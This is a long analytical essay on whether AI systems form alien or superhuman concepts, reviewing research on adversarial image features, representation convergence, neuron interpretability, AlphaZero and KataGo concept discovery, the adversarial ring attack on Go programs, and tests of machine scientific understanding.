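The AI researcher Murray Shanahan borrows the phrase "the space of possible minds" from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in this space human and animal minds, extraterrestrial ones, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every possible sort of AI. Aspects of mind that occur together in people may occur separately in other minds. A system could therefore use words much as people do but lack a body or have a very different kind of memory. According to Closer to Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds*, Shanahan later asked whether chatbots could belong among "conscious exotica", at the edge of what people can make sense of. But a system could have a very strange form of consciousness, or none, and still understand chemistry in a familiar way.

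In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, McGinn contrasts two views of minds. The first is that minds vary as much as bodies do. The second is that all minds with concepts can understand each other, because the same reality or the same genes shaped them. AI systems don't share our genes, so on the second view only a shared reality could keep their concepts close to ours.

Because language models learned from human writing, calling their understanding "alien" seems to some critics like a mystification. Eklund's point that a model may use human sentences with their ordinary structure supports this view, as does Downes's complaint that experts leave the supposed difference unexplained. Even Cappelen and Dever, who describe AI systems as both alien and familiar in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), point out that people built these systems to draw distinctions that are useful to people, such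 as between malignant and benign tumours.

The critics are right to object to the loose use of "alien". If a model writes that Paris is in France and represents anything by this, it probably represents the ordinary fact. Their argument is weaker for systems that learn from protein data or by playing games against themselves. It also doesn't rule out alien features inside a language model, because a pattern that no person has noticed can still help predict human text.

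### Can degrees be compared across kinds?

Degrees of understanding are straightforward to compare when only the mechanism or the source of content differs, because the target of understanding is the same. For example, a child and the rotating network can take the same addition test.

If an AI system organises its concepts differently from ours, measures of understanding may favour one way of organising them over the other. For example, whether an emerald is grue depends on the date of observation, while whether it is green does not. A robustness test designed around green would therefore mark a system that uses grue as fragile.

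Description length also depends on the language of the description, but only up to a point. If a program of c bits can translate between two languages in either direction, the shortest descriptions of a thing x in the two languages satisfy

|L₁(x) − L₂(x)| ≤ c.

Suppose that, for the earlier addition programs, the shortest description of the correct rule is 200 bits and that of the flawed rule with its stored answers is 10,700 bits. If translating between two languages takes 500 bits, the correct rule needs at most 700 bits in the other language and the flawed one at least 10,200, so the correct rule still has the shorter description. If translation takes 20,000 bits, the flawed rule could have the shorter one. The harder it is to translate between two systems, the less we can learn from comparing description lengths.

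If the content differs, we can compare the systems only on what they share. The blood-testing system predicts who will fall ill better than a doctor does, but that doesn't mean it understands the illness better overall, since the doctor may know how it spreads and how to treat it. With Ana and Ben, an examiner who understood everything on the test could at least defend a choice of weights. Here, perhaps nobody understands what it is to be gloobish well enough to say how much that understanding should count.

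## Do neural networks form concepts unlike human ones?

Image classifiers use patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a network that recognised a photograph of a panda. After researchers changed the pixels very slightly, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no difference. Researchers call a picture altered like this an adversarial example. Many thought such errors came from noise in the training data.

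Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns behind the errors carry real information. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph they picked a category at random, perhaps "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the dog as a cat, then labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, the altered photographs looked mislabelled.

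A new network trained on these pictures alone labelled 63.3% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call normal dogs cats, but the network trained on these relabelled pictures still got 43.7% of normal photographs right. On a second collection, drawn from the larger ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% for the first version and 64.4% for the stricter one.

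Ilyas and colleagues explain this by distinguishing useful features from robust ones. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in picture x. The feature is useful if, on average,

y × f(x) > 0,

and robust if, on average, this still holds after the worst small change δ that anyone could make to the picture:

min over δ of y × f(x + δ) > 0.

Suppose the shape of the ears scores 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a faint texture scores 0.1 and −0.1. If a small change to the image can shift either score by 0.2, a cat's ears still score at least 0.8, but its texture can drop to −0.1 and indicate a dog. The texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both the ears and the texture.

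These features don't account for every adversarial example, since another researcher built some that don't depend on them. But the experiment shows that the networks weren't just memorising noise.

### Real patterns or lens flares?

Buckner considers two ways to interpret patterns like the faint texture. They may be real features of the world that only an "alien" perception can detect. Many animals, for example, have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, so a bird may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Or the patterns may be artefacts, by-products of how the network processes pictures. A lens flare in a photograph helps us work out where the light was, even though the flare wasn't in the scene.

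Both kinds of pattern can help with prediction, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy alone. Buckner suggests checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether people can use it to change things. There is some evidence that different networks find the same patterns. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and when Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often by such examples. But this may be because the five designs share an artefact.

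The second check is hard to apply to photographs, because editing a picture doesn't change the animal, whether the edit alters faint texture or removes the ears. The check works better for something like proteins, where Buckner speculates that networks may use patterns too complex for people to grasp. If scientists could act on such a pattern and make a protein fold as they intended, it would be hard to dismiss the pattern as an artefact.

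People can also detect some of what the networks detect. Zhou and Firestone, whose work Buckner cites, showed people nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled. When asked which label a computer would choose, people usually did better than chance. Even the textures people can't see aren't clearly alien, if "alien" means that no amount of practice would let people master them. If people could learn to use these textures once an instrument made them visible, the difference would lie in our eyesight rather than our concepts.

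### How people and language models sort things

Language models may organise even familiar things differently from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three psychology studies of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

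The researchers sorted each model's internal vectors for the items into groups with the k-means algorithm. The groups matched the human categories fairly well, with an average score of about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models did worse on typicality. If a model represented typicality as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most models of the kind behind chatbots, though it reached 0.38 for BERT.

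Shani and colleagues then measured how people and models trade compression against fine distinctions. For N items in categories of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, their measure is

L = [log₂N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂n_c] + β × spread.

The part in brackets is the number of bits that an item's category conveys about which item it is. Eight items give 3 − 2 = 1 bit in two groups of four and 3 − 1 = 2 bits in four pairs. The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β is its weight, which the researchers set to 1. Smaller categories need more bits but have less spread, and a low L means a good balance between the two.

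The models' groups had a lower L than the human categories, regardless of the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

I think this result shows much less than that. The human data contain no coordinates, so the team apparently had to measure the spread of human categories in the models' own coordinates. K-means groups items to minimize spread in those coordinates, so its groups were almost bound to have less spread than the human categories. If it were run on a table of animals' weights, it might group a swan with a fox. Its groups would have less spread than "bird" and "mammal", but that wouldn't mean the table had more efficient concepts than people do.

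The typicality result is better evidence of a difference. But it is based on distances between the vectors for single words, and a model might represent typicality in some other way. The method also needs access to a model's internal vectors, so the team couldn't test the leading commercial models.

### Do networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are becoming more alike as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It proposes that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's image of prisoners who see only shadows of the real world.

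They compare networks by their nearest neighbours. Take a set of N pictures with captions. For picture i, let A_i be the k pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to it, and let B_i be the k pictures whose captions a language model represents as most similar to its caption. Then

alignment = (1/N) Σ |A_i ∩ B_i| / k,

where |A_i ∩ B_i| is the number of pictures on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists for a picture of a lighthouse share two pictures, that picture scores 0.2.

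Language models that predicted text better were more aligned with vision models, although the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,000 pictures and k set to 10, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike.

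Their explanation begins with how often things occur together. If "red" and "orange" each appear in 1% of passages, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.04%, that is four times the chance rate, and the logarithm of this ratio, log 4, measures their association. In an idealised world where pictures and texts record the same events, these associations would be the same in both, so networks that learn them would represent the same things as similar. To test this, the researchers worked out similarities between colours from text and from pictures, and both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

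Real pictures and texts contain different information, since a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse and a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech. But more detailed captions increased the alignment, as the theory predicts. Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems may not converge, and that some convergence may come from developers trying to build human-like systems.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges it on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), this work suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations. One check is to measure the alignment again after shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between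 performance and alignment appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Networks that match on this measure can still differ more broadly. For example, two networks may agree that lemons resemble limes but disagree about whether fruit is more like vegetables or sweets.

Some critics accept the alignment but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Huh and colleagues can answer that they mean a representation of that distribution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the harder problem that correlations don't determine what a state represents. Two networks, one with grue as a basic concept and the other with green, could group every emerald seen so far the same way and so count as perfectly aligned.

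Even if different networks converge on the same concepts, those concepts may not be human ones. The image networks that Ilyas and colleagues studied seem to share features that people can't see.

### Neurons with one readable job

For years the standard view was that a network's individual units, or neurons, usually don't stand for things people can name, which would make human concepts harder to find in the network. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

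Findings from late 2026 suggest that people can understand what many neurons do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that, when positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated jobs often develop from a single one. For instance, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The essay presents an informal working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

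*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron makes "John" more likely both for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has the simple role of promoting "John", but that role looks confused if we consider only the subjects that activate it.

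In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description in ordinary words predicts what a neuron does. They found that a judge model given a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The comparison was with random text, though, which is easier to rule out than a passage on a closely related subject. When they replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity simulated from its description, they regained 73% of the recoverable performance. The rest may reflect loose wording or something the description left out.

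These results make it less likely that language models consist mostly of concepts nobody can name. But neurons that are readable individually can still combine in ways people can't understand, just as doctors may know every protein in a blood sample but be unable to grasp the rule that makes it gloobish. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active per token for a model's predictions to remain almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Nobody can follow that many at once, even if each has a clear label.

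### New words for machine concepts

A familiar label can also hide differences between a machine's concept and the human one. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests calling what the neuron detects "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from sentiment as people understand it. The paper proposes coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

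To demonstrate this, they added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model. They froze the model's weights and trained only the vector for each new word, using pairs of better and worse responses to requests containing it. One word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word in the request, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

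Variety is a human concept, so this shows only that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. The test in the other direction used "good_M", a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained the word on those it scored highest and lowest. When asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for an "extremely not good_M" one, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma's average scores were 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of response and 3.2 for the second.

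The word gives people some insight into Gemma's preferences by revealing that it likes effusive answers and dislikes refusals. We can describe this in ordinary English, so it is not yet an alien concept. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that having a word for a concept doesn't mean we understand it. They argue that existing words are not enough because long descriptions are hard to use and combine. That is a good reason to coin words, but it would apply equally to a complicated human concept.

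They are more convincing about the risk of finding only what we look for. A researcher who trains probes for sentiment, safety and truth can learn whether a network contains something like these concepts, but not what else it contains. The search can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many standard methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

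Failing to find a human concept in a network doesn't show that the network uses an alien one. The network may hold a human concept that the researchers didn't think of, or combine several familiar ones. It may also store the right concept in a form that the probe can't detect. For example, linear probes failed to find whether Othello discs were black or white, but could find whether they belonged to the player about to move. The unexplained state may also be an artefact rather than a concept. To rule out these explanations, researchers need to show that the state helps the network succeed, then try to teach people what it tracks, as some have done with chess grandmasters.

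## What do superhuman game-playing systems know that people do not?

Chess programs can win by calculation instead of understanding. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching millions of positions per second, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* (2020). Its chess knowledge came from its programmers. So superhuman results do not prove that a system has a superhuman concept, meaning a unit of knowledge that helps the system succeed and that human experts lack.

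AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is harder to classify. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. KataGo, a Go program with a similar design, can play without the search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo's network alone is competitive with top professionals. Much of the skill is therefore in the network, but that skill could still be ordinary human knowledge applied more accurately.

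*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Its best-known example of superhuman knowledge is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, but a surprising move could come from any of the three sources.

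### Human concepts in a self-taught program

Much of what AlphaZero learned about chess is familiar to human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to read more than 100 human concepts, such as whether a player is in check, from every layer of the network at many points in training. Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then quickly became easier.

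The team also tested which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Material (the total value of a player's pieces) and space began to matter by step 2,000. King safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces became important only from about step 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those people use.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between successive versions before seeing these results. He thought the first big improvement was in judging material, the second in king safety, and the third in telling which attacks would succeed.

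The range of first moves in chess changed in opposite directions for people and AlphaZero. Early recorded human games nearly always began with the same move, and people later adopted others. AlphaZero started training with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. By the end of training, its preferences were as varied as an even choice among about seven moves, compared with about four for top players in the late twentieth century.

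Some of AlphaZero's preferences were probably accidents of training. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Two training runs gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and two others gave the other reply at least 89%. A preference that reverses when the same system is retrained is unlikely to reflect knowledge that people lack.

The probes also showed that calculation and knowledge are hard to separate. McGrath's team trained a probe to predict the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The network seems to have taken the capture into account before any search began.

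### Alien concepts or the next move?

Most human concepts became readable in the first half of AlphaZero's network. In later layers, they became no easier to read, and some became harder. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select a move or compute something that wasn't on the researchers' list of concepts.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a steeper decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Probes detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give about 50%. They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and the late layers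 drift towards "alien representations".

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model's last layers have to turn its assessment of the position into a choice of move, and they can discard the information behind that choice. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the activity at the symbol for the chosen move, where we would most expect this to happen. The third read the whole sequence, but it did poorly even in early layers, so its decline is weak evidence.

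Lomasov's team also used Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. When they trained the most accurate kind of probe on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960, its accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. That may be right, since the model also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. But the drop could also come from the probe, which may have learned cues specific to ordinary positions even if the model's representation is more general. The team also trained new probes on Chess960, but 40 positions per concept were too few to settle the question.

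To show that late layers hold superhuman concepts, researchers would have to find something in them that helps the system play and that experts don't know.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people do not know. They call what people know H and what the machine knows M, so these concepts lie in M − H. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space.

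When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of play to others. Let z_t⁺ be the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ its activity at step t of a rejected one. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest

‖v‖₁ = Σ|v_i|

such that

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t.

Minimising the sum makes v sparse, so most of its entries are zero. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, or a vector of zeros would satisfy it.)

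For example, suppose the activity is three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) for a rejected one. AlphaZero might prefer the first line because its second number is higher or because its third is lower. A second rejected line, (2, 4, 0), rules out the third number, which is even lower there. That leaves the second number, so v = (0, 1, 0). For this reason, Schut's team compared each preferred line with several rejected ones. To find advanced concepts, they concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

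They then filtered the vectors for teachability. For each vector, they collected positions where it favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The students learned much more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on the selected positions also improved their performance on random positions more, so part of the gain may have come from better training material in general rather than from learning one concept.

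The last filter was for novelty. The team ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from the grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. This filter tests what people play, which isn't quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster might know an idea but avoid it because one slip would lose the game.

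### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut's team then tried to teach the concepts to people. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They published the scores without saying which participant each belonged to.

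| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Given those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation gives at least 0.3, though the average gain would probably still be statistically significant.

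The published study also describes no control group, which is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange, AlphaZero-like moves in general, as the paper acknowledges. The team had controlled for something similar with the student networks by training some of them on random positions, and a second group of grandmasters could likewise have studied random AlphaZero positions. With only four participants, differences in puzzle difficulty also matter. The published paper calls the result a proof of concept.

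One of the puzzles shows what the new knowledge might be like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

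Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, but combining them here for a long-term advantage seems new. The preprint suggests that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in its priorities, giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. A grandmaster solved one puzzle on another concept but later rejected a similar plan in which AlphaZero gained space instead of winning back material. This may be superhuman knowledge, but it isn't clearly alien, because people can describe the plans in familiar terms and seem able to learn some of them.

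### What Go players learned

Professional Go players have had ten years to learn from superhuman programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studies how professionals' games changed between 1980 and 2026. Earlier studies it cites found that players exposed to AI made better and more novel moves but converged on fewer patterns.

Cerioli's team measured how far unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They used KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix of links. The tension is w if two groups are linked with strength w and nothing else is linked, and 2w if three groups are all linked to each other with that strength.

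Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to stop simplifying positions too early. Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007, then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and remained high. It is now close to the level in games between strong programs. Tension falls as amateurs get stronger, so better play alone probably doesn't explain the rise. The measure covers the first 200 moves, so the change isn't limited to memorised openings either.

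That is plausible, but the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, when programs were still much weaker than professionals. The study has no comparison group of professionals who didn't use AI, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused. It also can't show whether players understood why the programs left fights unresolved or only copied the habit.

### A losing pattern that amateurs can see

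The Go programs that professionals learn from have a weakness that an amateur can understand. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures an opponent's connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by any legal means. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's, and then to surround and capture the ring. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%.

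The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, which is already enough for superhuman play. It won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. A strong player on Wang's team learned the attacker's method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

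In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first by adding examples of the trap to its training. For the second, the team put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, in which any point can directly influence any other. They then trained new attackers against each system, with the system searching about 65,000 positions per move.

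| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of the trap in training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on, but failed against variants that look much the same to a human player. All the attackers in the table still captured rings. Another attacker instead tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games, though at a much lower search setting.

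Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result by alternating the two kinds of network layer. On 24 recorded games from the original attacker, the measured probability of the attack succeeding fell from 70% to 24%. But they didn't train a new attacker against their network, and Tseng's results show that resisting an old attack is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Their network was also better at recognising ladders, which are long zigzag chases that people can follow fairly easily. It recognised 80% of them, compared with 59% for an ordinary network.

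### How skill and a blind spot can coexist

A program can play superbly on average while misjudging a kind of position that it almost never meets. If a share q of its games contain the trap, and it wins a share a of the other games and b of these, its overall win rate is

(1 − q)a + qb.

Suppose a game-playing system wins 99% of ordinary games but only 5% of games that contain a particular trap. If the trap comes up in one game in 10,000, the system's overall win rate is still about 98.99%, and removing the weakness would raise the overall rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. Against an opponent who can set the trap in 95% of games, the system's win rate drops to about 10%.

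Learning by self-play can keep such positions rare, because both players have the same blind spot and neither is likely to set the trap. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. Search is of limited help because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may not find the danger until the capture is only a few moves away.

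Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the defended versions were trained on many examples of the trap and still lost to variants. KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method doesn't extend to large rings. People can use the general rule that a surrounded group with no way to stay alive will die, whatever its shape. The defended networks seem to have learned about particular rings instead, which is the kind of fragmented knowledge Freeborn's hypothesis predicts.

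The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. People may have blind spots that no one has found, because nobody can train an opponent for thousands of games against a professional whose play stays fixed. But a person who knows about the ring trap can explain it to a novice, who can then defend against rings of any shape. KataGo needed thousands of examples to resist one version of the trap, and it still lost to the next version.

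## Do scientific and mathematical AI systems understand what they discover?

A person who knows about KataGo's ring trap can teach a novice to avoid it. Some researchers use this kind of teaching to test whether a machine understands what it has found.

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would use it but would also want to grasp how it reached its predictions. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks say scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases knows that heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside, even if they can't say by how much.

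Krenn and colleagues turn this into two conditions, either of which is enough for a machine to count as understanding. The machine can recognise such consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. To test the second condition, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart in a range of contexts, the teacher understands the theory.

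A good textbook can also pass understanding on to an expert, so the second condition looks too weak by itself. The full test is better, because a textbook can't answer the referee's new questions. But the test may be too strict. Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understands something can always explain it to people. If some rules are too long for anyone to hold in mind, as the rule for "gloobish" blood samples might be, a system could understand one and still be unable to explain it to any student.

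There are also practical problems. Krenn and Champion (2026) say in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that the condition "without exact calculations" is hard to apply to an algorithm, and that nobody can run the teaching test on a large scale.

### Do people do better after the machine has taught them?

The AI researcher Donald Michie had proposed a more measurable standard in 1988. A "weak" learning system makes better predictions as it gets more data. A "strong" one also states what it has learned in symbols. An "ultra-strong" one teaches its rule to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone. If E is a set of examples, M(E) is the rule the machine learned from them, and C is people's average accuracy on new cases after studying one or the other, the ultra-strong standard requires

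C(M(E)) > C(E).

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested this with 43 students who knew some logic programming. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a made-up chemical relation, and a program called Metagol learned the rule from examples. Twenty-two students then tried to work out the rule from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they read Metagol's rule, they averaged 5.24 on similar questions.

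Practice probably explains little of this gain. Another 21 students, who read the rule before answering any questions, averaged 4.33, which is far above 1.76 and not significantly different from 5.24.

Metagol therefore met Michie's standard, but this is more evidence about its rule than about Metagol, since the students would presumably have learned just as much if a person had written the same rule. The students also already had the concept of a grandparent and only failed to recognise it when it was disguised. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves faced something closer to new knowledge, though that study had no comparison group.

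Michie's standard has an advantage over asking people whether they now understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, add that after-the-fact explanations can create a false sense of understanding, especially when they mimic human reasoning. A student with only that false sense will probably do badly on new cases.

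### Designs that work for unknown reasons

Krenn's research group uses algorithms to design physics experiments and has had mixed success in learning from the designs. Some of them produce entangled photons, whose properties are linked in a way that classical physics can't explain. Working out why such a design works usually takes weeks. The group therefore built Theseus, an algorithm that represents an experiment as a graph and removes the parts the experiment doesn't need. When Theseus solved a problem about entangling qubits, which have two levels, the researchers immediately saw why the solution worked and extended the idea to systems with more levels.

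They found AI-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors harder to understand. According to Krenn and Champion, an AI system found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than those that hundreds of researchers had developed over decades. Physicists can check this by calculation, but after half a year of analysis, the team still couldn't say why the designs worked.

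Theseus advanced human understanding, since people recognised the idea and applied it elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that even if the program had recognised and applied the idea itself, it wouldn't be clear that it understood, because it still couldn't explain the idea in terms of quantum theory. Most people would expect at least that explanation from a physicist, though many would say that a technician who could reliably reuse the idea understood part of it.

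Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside a machine is the best way to learn from it. They argue that people learn from each other by talking rather than by examining each other's neurons, and so propose building AI teachers that explain discoveries, set exercises and answer questions.

### Looking for new biology inside protein models

Many biologists are looking inside AI models anyway. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids much as a chatbot's model learns to predict words. It may pick up patterns that biologists haven't yet described. Researchers look for these patterns with sparse autoencoders, the same tool used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

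In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) searched for motifs, short patterns in a protein's amino acid chain with a particular function, such as binding to another molecule. Finding motifs by experiment is slow, and the main database contains only about 350. The team trained an autoencoder with 40,960 features on the activity of the model ESM2 as it processed 2.3 million proteins. Because a motif usually spans several amino acids, they penalised features that switched on at one position without similar activity nearby.

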